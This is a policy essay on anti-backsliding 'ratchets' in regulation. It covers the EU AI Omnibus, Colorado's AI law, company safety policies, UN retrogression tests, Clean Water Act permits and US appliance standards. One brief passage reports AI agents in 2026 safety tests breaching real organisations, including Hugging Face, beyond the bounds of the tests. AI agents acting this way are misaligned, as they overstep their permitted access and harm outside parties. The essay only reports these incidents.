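The EU's AI Omnibus is the largest relaxation of an AI law so far. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 as the first substantive amendment to the AI Act, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus delays the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or borrowers, by sixteen months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delays the duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts by a year, to August 2028.

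The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation in member states, which made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected. This explanation has some independent support. Armangau quotes the director general of TIC Council, which represents the companies that test AI systems for compliance. She said many states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities, and that testing companies could not get official status without those authorities.

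EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil-society organisations, replies that the EU should have supplied guidance and money instead of reopening the law. It warns that companies now know they can challenge a duty again after it is adopted but before it applies. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor took a middle position in a joint opinion, supporting simplification as long as it didn't lower the protection of fundamental rights. According to Pingen's summary in eucrim, they were also concerned about the delay and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

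Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus for changing too little. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only postponed the problem. If she is right, the mistaken rule remains in the law and will still take effect.

The delay could be permanent for some systems. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling a single unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years. EDRi points out that this gives companies reason to launch before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

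The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The recitals say the old duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones, without claiming that it had failed to improve anyone's understanding. Late standards can justify postponing the high-risk duties, but they are irrelevant to this change.

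A ratchet on each requirement would have blocked both changes. The high-risk duties would have applied in August 2026 without the standards and authorities that companies needed to comply. Governments could have hurried to put these in place or quietly declined to enforce the duties. Non-enforcement would have relaxed the law without breaking the ratchet, and other states would have found it harder to detect than a published amendment.

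Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators set fixed dates for the duties instead of tying them to the publication of standards. If the standards are late again, the same dispute will return in 2027.

### Colorado's replaced law

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. AI companies and Governor Jared Polis soon objected that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed its start from February to June 2026. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* reports that xAI sued to overturn the law on 9 April 2026, that the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and that legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May.

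The Colorado Senate passed the bill by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Governor Polis signed it on 14 May, so the original law never took effect.

*The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, reports that Colorado no longer requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They also no longer have to run a risk management programme, assess the impact of their systems every year, or report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. From January 2027, they must tell people when software materially influences a decision about them, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", offer a review by a trained person who can overrule the software.

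The new law is stricter in a few places. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), it ends the exemption for small businesses and the legal protection for companies that followed a recognised risk management framework.

Colorado adopted the detailed regulations in November 2026, but the attorney general can't enforce the law yet. Under a court order that both sides requested, xAI has 28 days after the adoption to ask for an injunction, and enforcement must wait until 14 days after the court rules on that request. xAI may decide not to file, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), which describes the position on 27 November. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) points out that the order limits enforcement but does not invalidate the law, so companies still have to comply from 1 January.

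Observers disagree about whether Colorado's new law is a retreat. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results, while Jones Walker considers it the clearest case of retrenchment in AI regulation anywhere. The timing doesn't settle the disagreement. In autumn 2025, months before xAI sued, Polis had convened the group that recommended the changes, so the lawsuit did not start the rewrite. But legislators introduced the bill four days after the court order and passed it in little more than a week, while the federal government was challenging the old law in court.

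A ratchet on each individual requirement would have forbidden replacing the old law with the new one. A ratchet on overall protection would have required someone to compare annual impact assessments with a right to human review, and nobody has data on how much discrimination either prevents. The old law would have produced some of that data, because companies would have had to examine their systems every year. The new law relies more on individuals to notice that a decision about them was wrong.

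Legislators relaxed both the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's original law before any company had to comply, so they had forecasts of the costs but no measurements of the benefits. If a ratchet held an AI rule in place for a year or two, researchers could measure its benefits, as they did for the American lead limits. That is a reason to delay relaxing rules, but not to forbid relaxing them permanently.

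### Company policies and competitors

AI companies write their own safety policies and can revise them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

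Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a company that stops alone gives up the lead to less careful rivals and leaves the world no safer. If so, the old promise was a mistaken rule, because pausing would not have reduced the risk. Critics can reply that the promise was valuable because it required a sacrifice, and that a company that drops it when competition intensifies has done what the promise was supposed to prevent. Nobody saw how a pause would have worked, so the evidence doesn't show which side is right.

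Other companies made their safeguards conditional earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic also wrote in its 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

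These clauses address the fear of free riders that made players in the laboratory hold back, but they could also let a state avoid a ratchet. A state that pledges to test all large models for as long as its main rivals do the same can stop when a rival stops, without breaking its pledge. A ratchet agreement that allowed such conditions would offer little protection against competitive pressure, though banning them might lead states to make weaker pledges.

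### Rules that were too weak

Early AI rules have also been too lax. The AI Act's original list of banned practices omitted "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. The Omnibus adds a ban on AI systems made to generate such images or child sexual abuse material, and on systems that foreseeably do so because their providers failed to take reasonable precautions. EDRi agrees that the harms are real but thinks legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure.

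Legislators passed the ban and the postponement in one law. A ratchet would have allowed the ban but blocked the postponement, which could have held up the ban too if some legislators had supported it only as part of the package. The American laws that replaced the Delaney Clause's pesticide rule and the oxygen requirement were bargains of this kind.

A different gap became visible in 2026, when AI models breached real organisations during safety tests. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

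Many early rules focus on when a developer releases a model. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Requiring more tests before release would not have prevented these breaches, and might have created more opportunities for them unless the rule also set standards for containing the tests. SB 53 comes closer to addressing them because it requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from the models they use internally.

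Governments can close this gap by adding requirements, which a ratchet permits. But they may also need to loosen a requirement, which a plain ratchet forbids. Suppose a state has pledged that every large model will undergo a particular cybersecurity test, and the test turns out to be dangerous. The state would have to suspend the test while engineers made it safe. A pledge to halt risky training after an incident raises a similar problem. If the pledge doesn't say when the halt ends, resuming the training counts as a relaxation, so governments might hesitate to order a halt at all.

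Delay in tightening a weak rule also has drawbacks. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the first draft, which did not include them. The Commission could not fine developers for breaches until August 2026. A ratchet would have made each of those duties permanent, giving the companies that opposed them another reason to resist.

### Which changes were corrections

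Some changes added to a rule, and the table marks these as tightening. The table is based on the assumptions that a ratchet applies to each requirement separately and, for comparison, that it covers companies and American states as well as countries.

No change counts as clear backsliding, but only because none of the relaxed rules had been in force long enough, or studied well enough, to show that it worked. Some of the disputed changes may well have been backsliding. The two clear corrections concern requirements that nobody could meet or that no longer measured anything useful. Those flaws are easier to establish than whether a rule's benefits justify its burdens.

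| Change | Would a ratchet have blocked it? | Mark | Readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU adds duties for general-purpose models to its 2021 draft (2022–2024) | No | Tightening | The draft had missed the most important new systems. |
| China adds rules for generative AI to its deep synthesis rules (2023) | No | Tightening | The older rules suited deepfakes better than chatbots. |
| China softens the accuracy duty in its generative AI draft (2023) | No, because it was still a draft | Correction | No developer could have guaranteed accurate output. |
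| United States revokes the 2023 order with its 10²⁶ threshold (2025) | Yes, unless the country left the agreement | Disputed | *Correction:* the order burdened developers on the basis of a crude measure. *Backsliding:* the government gave up a cheap source of early warning. |
| OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified (2026) | Yes, if a pledge had named the benchmark | Correction | Flawed tests and exposure during training had made the scores unreliable. |
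| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (2026) | Yes | Disputed | *Correction:* a lone pause would have helped less careful rivals. *Backsliding:* the promise gave way to the competitive pressure it was meant to withstand. |
| Colorado replaces its 2024 AI law (2026) | Yes | Disputed | *Correction:* notice and human review help the people affected at lower cost. *Backsliding:* companies no longer have to look for discrimination and prevent it. |
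| EU postpones its high-risk duties (2026) | Yes | Disputed | *Correction:* companies could not comply efficiently without standards and authorities. *Backsliding:* people go without protection for longer, and systems launched before the new dates may stay exempt. |
| EU softens its AI literacy duty (2026) | Yes | Disputed | *Correction:* a uniform duty burdened small companies. *Backsliding:* staff may understand less about the systems they use. |
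| EU bans nudification systems (2026) | No | Tightening | The original list of banned practices had left them out. |

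## Justified relaxation: tests from human rights law and US water and energy law

When the EU and Colorado relaxed their AI rules, no law required them to show that the rules had failed. An exception for justified relaxation would require that, and other fields of law have used similar tests. The UN covenant on economic and social rights lets a state take a backward step if it can justify doing so. The US Clean Water Act lists the reasons a regulator may loosen a pollution permit. US law on household appliance efficiency has a ratchet with no general exception for mistakes, so anyone who thinks a standard is mistaken has to seek relief some other way.

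### Human rights: the state must justify a backward step

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes rights to health care, housing, education and social security. Many countries can't provide all of these at once, so the covenant requires each state to work towards them progressively, using its maximum available resources. A state could abuse this flexibility by reducing what it already provides and blaming a lack of money.

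In 1990 the committee of experts that monitors the covenant addressed this problem in one sentence of General Comment 3, a guide to what the treaty requires. The committee wrote that "deliberately retrogressive measures" need the most careful consideration, and that a state must fully justify them with reference to all the rights in the covenant and to the full use of its available resources. Warwick (2019), in *Unwinding retrogression*, thinks the sentence could have been little more than a stern warning to states that were making slow progress. The committee did not use the idea again until 1999, but then included some version of it in nearly every general comment.

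General Comment 19, on social security, contains an especially detailed version. Paragraph 42 sets a strong presumption against retrogressive measures. The state has the burden of proving that it considered all the alternatives carefully and that the measure is justified. The committee then looks at:

- whether the state had a reasonable justification;
- whether it examined alternatives comprehensively;
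- whether the people affected genuinely took part in examining the measure and the alternatives;
- whether the measure discriminates, directly or indirectly;
- whether it will have a sustained impact on the right to social security or an unreasonable impact on rights people have already acquired, or will deprive anyone of the minimum essential level;
- whether anybody at the national level independently reviewed it.

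Suppose a government wants to abolish a rent benefit for poor tenants because researchers have found that landlords raised rents by the full amount of the benefit. It could cite the research as justification, but it would also have to compare other ways of helping, consult tenants, check who would lose most and obtain an independent review. Because a state must make full use of its resources, it would probably have to spend the money on something that helps tenants more. A government that wanted to abolish a successful benefit to pay for a tax cut would find these requirements much harder to meet.

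The criteria can therefore help tell a correction from backsliding, but none of them is specifically about whether the old measure worked. A government in a real budget crisis might meet them while cutting a programme that worked well.

In May 2012, when many governments were cutting spending after the financial crisis, the committee's chairperson sent all the member states a shorter set of tests. A cut could last only as long as the crisis. It had to be necessary and proportionate, meaning that any other policy, or doing nothing, would harm these rights more. It could not discriminate, and the government had to take every possible step, including tax measures, to protect disadvantaged people. The cut also had to leave a minimum core of each right intact.

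These tests are looser in some ways, because they omit independent review and the participation of the people affected. But they are stricter for mistaken policies, because they require cuts to be temporary, and a government that finds its rent benefit useless wants to abolish it for good. The chairperson was writing about austerity, not about repairing failed policies.

Warwick counts nine versions of the doctrine in the committee's work. Some differ only slightly, while others differ in their basic concepts. The committee also alternates between "retrogressive", "regressive" and "step backwards" without explaining whether the same tests apply to each. Neither a state planning a relaxation nor its critics can be sure which test it will face. Warwick thinks this confusion helps explain why the committee has rarely used the doctrine. In the five years after the financial crisis, its published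 assessments of individual states mentioned the doctrine only nine times, although austerity was seriously harming social and economic rights.

The committee's 18 independent experts mostly work from reports that states submit every few years, and states don't have to follow its conclusions. A government can relax a policy without the committee's permission and justify the change later. This makes it easy to correct mistakes quickly, but also to backslide, since a government that fails the tests loses little except reputation.

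Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a backward step. Warwick builds on work by Aoife Nolan, Nicholas Lusiani and Christian Courtis, who distinguish a weaker legal guarantee from a decline in what people enjoy in practice. If a state repeals a law guaranteeing social housing, the guarantee is weaker as soon as the repeal takes effect. People can also become worse off while the law stays the same, if more of them need housing than the state can supply.

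Lawyers can compare legal texts before parliament votes, and so object early. But that comparison would count abolishing the useless rent benefit as a backward step, because the law would promise tenants less. A reviewer who looked at results could see that tenants had lost nothing. However, reviewers who rely on results usually have to wait until harm appears and then show that the policy caused it.

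### The Clean Water Act: listed exceptions and a floor

American factories and sewage works need a permit to discharge pollutants into rivers and lakes, and regulators normally have to renew it at least every five years. Permits contain two main kinds of limit. Technology-based limits reflect what treatment equipment can achieve. Water-quality-based limits reflect how much pollution the water can take while staying clean enough for uses such as fishing or swimming.

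In 1987 Congress added section 402(o) to the Clean Water Act to stop regulators from loosening certain limits when they renew or change a permit. EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers’ Manual* (2010) explains how it works. The prohibition covers two situations:

- An official used professional judgement to set a technology-based limit for one plant, and the EPA later issued a more lenient national standard. The plant has to keep its stricter limit.
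- The limit is based on a state standard, such as a standard for water quality.

Separate EPA regulations restrict most other kinds of relaxation.

The Act then lists exceptions. A regulator may loosen a limit for any of these reasons:

- The plant has changed materially and substantially.
- New information has appeared that would have justified a looser limit when the regulator issued the permit.
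- The regulator made a technical mistake or misinterpreted the law when issuing the permit.
- An event beyond the company's control, such as a natural disaster, gives good cause, and no remedy is reasonably available.
- The regulator has modified the permit under certain other sections of the Act.
- The company has installed the required treatment equipment and run it properly but still can't meet the limit. In this case the new limit can be no looser than what the equipment achieved.

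The exceptions for new information and technical mistakes deal most directly with mistaken rules, but Congress restricted both. The exception for technical mistakes doesn't apply to water-quality-based limits, and new information counts only if it wasn't available when the regulator issued the permit. A test like this could have made it harder to relax the American oxygen requirement for petrol, because the requirement's supporters could have argued that the danger to drinking water was already known when it was adopted.

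Revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count as new information either. In one of EPA's examples, a state relaxes its treatment standard for faecal bacteria. A sewage works that has been violating its permit asks for a matching limit while the river still has too many bacteria. EPA says the permit limit can't be relaxed. Otherwise a state could escape the ratchet by loosening the standard behind a permit and then citing that change as a reason to loosen the permit.

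This restriction stops a government from treating its own change of mind as evidence, but it also makes some corrections harder. If the state relaxed the standard because scientists had found it unnecessarily strict, the sewage works would need to rely on the scientists' findings rather than the new standard.

EPA also accepts section 303(d)(4) as a separate basis for loosening limits based on state standards. If a river doesn't yet meet its standard, a regulator may loosen a limit that came from a pollution budget for the whole river, as long as the river will meet the standard or the state formally drops the use that the river fails to support, such as swimming. If the river already meets its standard, the change must fit the state's policy against letting clean water get worse.

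### From 60 to 75 milligrams, but not to 100

EPA gives a hypothetical example of how the rules fit together. A factory's permit limits suspended solids, the particles that make water cloudy, to 60 milligrams per litre. The limit came from a pollution budget for the river, which still has too many suspended solids. The factory discharges 100 milligrams per litre and asks the regulator to raise the limit to match. New modelling shows that the river would meet its standard if the limit were 75.

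The regulator may raise the limit to 75 but not to 100. The modelling shows that the old limit was stricter than the river needed, which justifies some relaxation, but also that the river would fail its standard at 100. A limit of 100 would satisfy the national technology standard for the factory's industry, but the discharge has to satisfy both standards.

The factory's new limit is 25% higher than the old one, but the factory still has to cut its actual discharge by a quarter. The regulator corrects only the mistaken part of the limit.

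Even if a company qualifies for an exception, section 402(o)(3) bars any relaxed limit that would violate the national technology standards or the water quality standards, including the state's policy on protecting clean water. A factory hit by a flood, for instance, could qualify for a relaxed limit, but not one that would make the river fail its water quality standard.

Sometimes evidence that a limit is stricter than necessary isn't enough to loosen it. In another of EPA's examples, a sewage works meets its limit, the river is clean, and new data on the river's flow show that it would stay clean under a looser limit. The new-information exception requires a decrease in pollution when the limit is based on water quality, so the state would have to make other polluters discharge less. The sewage works might still get a looser limit under section 303(d)(4), if the state's policy on clean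 water allows it.

EPA also considers a company whose permit limits the overall toxicity of its discharge. The company has found that a single pollutant causes the toxicity, and it wants a limit on that pollutant instead. The regulator can probably make this change if the company has enough data to show that the water will stay safe, but EPA suggests that the regulator might keep monitoring overall toxicity in case another source appears. The Clean Air Act has more detailed rules on equivalent measures.

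A company that wants a looser permit has to apply for it and usually supplies the data. The permit writer, typically a state agency official, decides whether to grant it and has to explain the decision in a public document. The public can comment on the draft, and opponents can challenge the final permit. Officials and the public therefore have a chance to stop backsliding before it happens, which the UN committee rarely has.

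The example works because the river has a standard for how clean it should be, independent of any permit. Without that standard, the regulator couldn't have known that 75 was acceptable and 100 was not. AI regulators have no comparable measure of risk. Even for rivers, the answer depends on how accurate the modelling is, and a company that pays for a model has an interest in the result. EPA's examples are also hypothetical, so they explain the tests but don't show how well officials apply them.

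### Appliance standards: strict tests at the start and none afterwards

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 is the basis of American efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators, furnaces and dishwashers. Congress set some of the standards itself and authorised the Energy Department to tighten them. The department must review each standard at least every six years and either propose an amendment or explain why none is needed. But an anti-backsliding clause forbids amendments that would let a product use more energy or be less efficient, according to CRS's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025). The department can therefore only keep or tighten a standard after each review, as under a weak ratchet.

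The law is meant to prevent mistakes before the department adopts a standard. A new standard must be technologically feasible and economically justified, and must save a significant amount of energy. The department can't adopt one if opponents prove that it would probably make products with distinct "performance characteristics" unavailable. Anyone a standard would harm has 60 days to challenge it in court.

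These checks rely on forecasts of prices, energy use and consumers' behaviour. The clause has no equivalent of the Clean Water Act's new-information exception, so it makes no allowance for a forecast that proves wrong ten years later. In 2016 the department created a narrow procedure for correcting errors, such as typing or calculation mistakes, before it formally publishes a standard, but the ratchet applies after publication.

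A court confirmed this in 2004, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham*. In January 2001, as President Clinton left office, the department published a standard that would raise the minimum efficiency rating of central air conditioners from 10 to 13. President Bush's administration delayed it and then replaced it with a standard of 12. The court ruled that once the department publishes a standard, the clause restricts its power to weaken that standard "at any point thereafter", even if manufacturers don't have to comply for years.

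The ruling stops a new government from discarding its predecessor's standards before anyone has tried them. It also lets an outgoing government bind the next one to a standard whose costs nobody has yet measured.

The table compares how the three ratchets treat different reasons for relaxing a rule.

| Reason | UN covenant | Clean Water Act | Appliance law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The regulator made a technical mistake | Can support the state's justification | Allowed for some technology-based limits; water-quality-based limits need another route | Too late after publication |
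| New evidence shows that a looser rule would be enough | Can support the state's justification | Allowed within the floor, but often only if pollution decreases | Not allowed |
| Companies have tried to comply and can't | Can support the state's justification | Allowed, but only to the level they achieved | No general exception |
| A new government wants less regulation | Not enough by itself | Not enough by itself | Not allowed |

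### The rescissions proposed in 2025

On 12 May 2025 the Energy Department announced that it would propose eliminating or reducing 47 regulations, most of them related to appliance efficiency. Some proposals would return a product to the standard Congress originally set, and others would remove products from the programme.

According to CRS, the department argued that the anti-backsliding clause would not prevent this because the clause only stops the department from going below the minimum that Congress set, so the department could undo any tightening of its own. It also argued that the clause covers only products that Congress named and doesn't apply to certain standards for water use.

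The argument about minimums is hard to reconcile with the 2004 ruling, because an air conditioner standard of 12 was still above the 10 that Congress had required. The argument about water has more support, because a different appeals court had written that the department never had power to regulate the water use of dishwashers and washing machines.

The Department of Energy (2025) proposed rescinding the standards for battery chargers because it had tentatively concluded that they were not economically justified, and because they conflicted with a policy of reducing regulatory burdens as much as possible. Evidence that a standard costs more than it saves would be a good reason to correct it, but a policy of reducing burdens applies to every standard, including those that work.

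The Appliance Standards Awareness Project (2026) and five other organisations defended the clause in a joint letter. They argued that abolishing a standard lowers the required efficiency, just as weakening it does. Congress would hardly have forbidden the department to weaken a standard slightly but left it free to abolish it.

They also argued that the clause helps manufacturers, who can invest in efficient products without worrying that the standard will disappear. The letter quotes the manufacturers' own trade associations. Appliance makers warned that weaker standards would strand millions of dollars of investment, and a plumbing association feared that foreign companies already selling less efficient taps would gain an advantage.

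This is some of the most direct evidence that companies value a rule they expect to last. But companies that have already paid to comply also benefit when a standard keeps out cheaper rivals, so their opposition to a rollback doesn't show that the standard is good for consumers.

The two sides also disagree about what the standards have achieved. A letter from SEEC (2026), a group of House Democrats concerned with energy and the environment, claims that the standards saved consumers and businesses nearly $105 billion on utility bills in 2024. In the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright says such mandates have raised prices and forced people to buy dryers that need several cycles. The savings figure doesn't account for higher purchase prices, and Wright's complaint about dryers isn't evidence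 about other appliances, such as furnaces. A valve would require evidence about which individual standards are mistaken, and neither claim provides it.

The clause, or the risk of losing in court, may have slowed the department down so far. In November 2026, *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) still described the department as "considering" cutbacks, including the rescissions it had proposed 18 months earlier. But rulemaking is slow anyway, so this doesn't prove that the clause caused the delay.

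In April 2026 the Department of Energy made a small correction that the anti-backsliding clause did not cover (*Energy Conservation Program*, 2026). It abolished a 2016 requirement that manufacturers report sales of certain spare power supplies, which were exempt from the efficiency standards if made before February 2020. By November 2025 the department had found only 17 exempt models in a database of about 13,000. The Center for Biological Diversity objected that abolishing the requirement violated the clause, but the department replied that it had not changed any efficiency standard. A ratchet that covers only the main requirements can leave regulators free to remove obsolete paperwork.

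### Congress and the courts as ways out

Congress can repeal a standard despite the clause. The Congressional Review Act lets it cancel a recent regulation by simple majorities in both houses. In May 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled recent standards for tankless gas water heaters, commercial refrigeration equipment, and walk-in coolers and freezers.

A resolution of this kind cancels the whole regulation, so Congress can't use it to correct one part and keep the rest. It also bars the department from issuing a substantially similar regulation unless Congress passes a new law, so the department can't easily restore a cancelled standard even if it was sound. The resolutions therefore replaced a ratchet that blocked weaker standards with something close to a ratchet that blocks stricter ones.

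The courts offer another way to undo a locked-in standard, as a dispute over gas furnaces and commercial water heaters shows. Traditional models send hot exhaust gases up a chimney. More efficient "condensing" models reuse some of that heat, but produce moisture and need different, corrosion-resistant vents. In 2023 the department adopted standards that only condensing models can meet.

The gas industry says these standards break the rule that a standard may not make products with distinct performance characteristics unavailable. The American Gas Association's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) argues that working with an existing chimney is such a characteristic. It cites the department's own finding of difficult installations in roughly 40% of furnace replacements. Supporters of the standards answer that both types of furnace heat a home equally well, and that the difference is in installation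 cost. The department had found in 2021 that consumers could switch in every case, although some would need building work.

In January 2021, at the end of President Trump's first term, the Department of Energy decided that traditional venting was a protected feature. In December 2021, under President Biden, it decided the opposite. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the resulting standards by two votes to one in November 2025. The Department of Justice then told the Supreme Court, in its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), that the government now agreed with the gas industry and that the Department of Energy was considering new rules to correct its errors.

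A regulator that thinks its rule is mistaken would normally revise it, but the states and environmental groups that defended the standards pointed to the anti-backsliding clause. The American Gas Association replied that if the clause prevents a revision, "no future rulemaking can remedy the error", which makes it more important for the courts to intervene.

On 8 June 2026 the Supreme Court (2026) cancelled the appeals court's judgment without deciding who was right, and told that court to reconsider the case in light of the government's new position. The standards stay in effect in the meantime, and the appeals court could still uphold them, according to Neustater, Welling and Mann (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards*. No new decision is known as of December 2026.

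Opponents had a clearer success in August 2026, when another appeals court ordered the department to reconsider its 2024 standards for ovens, stoves and cooktops (Farah, 2026, *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*). The judges criticised the department for not following proper procedure, according to Brewer (2026) in *5th Circ. Douses Biden-Era Gas Stove Efficiency Regs*.

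Court review is a poor substitute for an escape valve because judges mainly ask whether the department followed the law when it adopted the standard. A procedural error could lead them to strike down a standard that works well, and they would normally uphold a properly adopted one even if later evidence showed that it cost far more than it saved.

### The proposal of July 2026

The US Department of Energy's latest proposal would make it harder to tighten appliance standards in future. It would not repeal any existing standard, according to *DOE Proposes Major Changes to Appliance Standards Rulemaking Process* (2026) by HARDI, a trade association of heating and cooling distributors.

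Foley's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the main changes. A new standard would have to reduce a product's energy use by at least 10% over 30 years or save at least two quadrillion British thermal units. The department would generally treat a standard as unjustified if it raised a product's installed cost by more than 10%, left more than 20% of consumers worse off, or took longer than half the product's life to pay for itself. For a dishwasher that lasts 12 years, the energy savings would have to cover the added cost within six years.

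The department would have to follow the prescribed steps when it made standards stricter or extended them to more products, but not when it loosened them. It justifies the difference by arguing that stricter standards are more likely to raise manufacturers' costs, force redesigns and burden consumers. SEEC objects that Congress never required these steps and that they would make it substantially harder to adopt new standards.

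The anti-backsliding clause gives the department another reason for caution, since it may not be able to undo a mistake. In the ratchet experiments, players who could not reduce their contributions started low, and a government that can't relax standards might similarly set fewer of them. But the department's stated reasons are cost and consumer choice. It also adopted many of the same restrictions in 2020, and the next administration was able to reverse them because the clause doesn't cover procedures.

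### Whether an escape valve would have prevented attempts at repeal

In Rosendorff and Milner's model of trade agreements, a government with no way to escape one intolerable commitment may abandon the whole agreement. The appliance dispute is a rough test of whether opponents pursued broad repeal because they had no narrower option.

Most of the evidence suggests that the Trump administration would have sought broad repeal anyway, since it attacked regulations that no ratchet protected. The president revoked the 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and in April 2025 he ordered agencies to add expiry dates to many kinds of regulation. The Congressional Review Act would also have remained attractive, because it lets Congress cancel a standard without proving anything about it. A valve that required evidence would have been slower and less certain.

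The gas industry's complaint was narrower, so a valve might have made more difference in that dispute. A test like the Clean Water Act's could have let the department relax the furnace standard for homes where new vents were impractical and keep it for the others. However, the industry had asked the department to protect traditional venting in 2018, and it first went to court in 2022, before the department adopted the standards. It might have fought the standards just as hard if they had been easy to revise.

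The clause has probably had more effect on how opponents argue. Because it has no exception for standards that prove uneconomic, the department can relax one only by claiming that the clause doesn't cover it at all. If a court agreed that the clause protects only the minimums set by Congress, the department could undo decades of its own standards, including the ones that save consumers money. Under the Clean Water Act, by contrast, a factory with a good case can get a limit of 75 instead of 60 without weakening anyone else's permit.

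Lev, Hodges and Neal (2026), in *Upholding Energy Efficiency Rules If DOE Eases Enforcement*, report that bills pending in Congress would restrict the department's power to set standards and could lead it to revoke some in certain circumstances. Such a law could help correct mistaken standards if it required evidence that the particular standard had failed. Without that requirement, it would make sound standards just as easy to revoke.

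## Sunset clauses and substitution of equivalent measures

Under tests like those in human rights or water law, a state has to show that relaxing a rule is justified, and for a new rule the evidence often doesn't exist yet. The other two ways to change a rule under a ratchet, sunset-and-replace clauses and equivalent substitution, don't require proof that the old rule was a mistake.

### What applies when a rule expires

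A permanent law stays in force until the legislature repeals it, while a temporary one lapses unless the legislature renews it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) describes this default as the only formal difference between the two. The default matters a great deal in practice because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. The corn states could preserve the American oxygen requirement for petrol by blocking its repeal. If the requirement had carried an expiry date, they would have needed a majority to renew it.

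Sound rules become easier to lose for the same reason. Gersen recounts that Congress let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. Opponents didn't have to show that the ban had failed.

A sunset-and-replace clause is meant to prevent gaps in regulation by requiring a new rule to replace the expiring one. But legislators may not agree on a replacement in time, so the clause also has to specify what applies if they don't. It could let the old rule lapse, keep it in force, or impose a stricter one.

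Suppose a law requires 80 days of safety testing for every new AI model, and by its expiry date both chambers of the legislature think that is too long. One chamber wants 20 days and the other wants 60, and each prefers the option closest to its own figure. Both must approve any replacement law.

| What applies without a deal | Successors that both chambers could accept |
| --- | --- |
| No testing | 20 to 40 days |
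| The old rule of 80 days | 40 to 60 days |
| A stricter rule of 100 days | 20 to 60 days |

If the fallback is no testing, the first chamber can live with failure and will reject anything above 40 days. If the old rule continues, the second chamber can afford to wait and will reject anything below 40. A fallback of 100 days is bad enough for both that neither gains much by holding out. (The numbers are invented, and the table omits deals that both chambers would want to change in the same direction.)

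*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* presents a formal model in which whether legislators renew a temporary policy depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if it expired, not on the temporary policy itself. A sunset clause can therefore preserve a mistaken rule if the fallback is worse, or end a sound one if enough legislators are happy with the fallback.

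The American tax cuts of 2017 fit this pattern. Many were due to expire in December 2025, when the earlier, higher rates would have returned. Underhill and Ayres (2022) report in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that the expiry dates reduced the law's projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. They also report that watchdogs called this a way to hide the true cost, because a later Congress would probably renew the cuts. In July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent. Letting them lapse would have raised taxes for most households, which is hard for a politician to defend whether or not the cuts had achieved their purpose.

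A harsh fallback puts pressure on both sides to agree, but it can take effect if they don't. In 2011 Congress scheduled $1.2 trillion of automatic spending cuts in case a special committee failed to agree on a better plan. The cuts were meant to be so unattractive that the committee would have to agree. It didn't, and the cuts began in March 2013.

If an international ratchet requires each new rule to be at least as strong as the one it replaces, the state in the example can replace its 80 days of testing only with 80 days or more. The state then has to debate the rule when it expires but can't shorten the testing period. A sunset clause lets the state correct a mistaken rule only if it exempts the new rule from comparison with the expired one, or at least bases the comparison on overall protection instead of each requirement.

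### Real review or routine renewal

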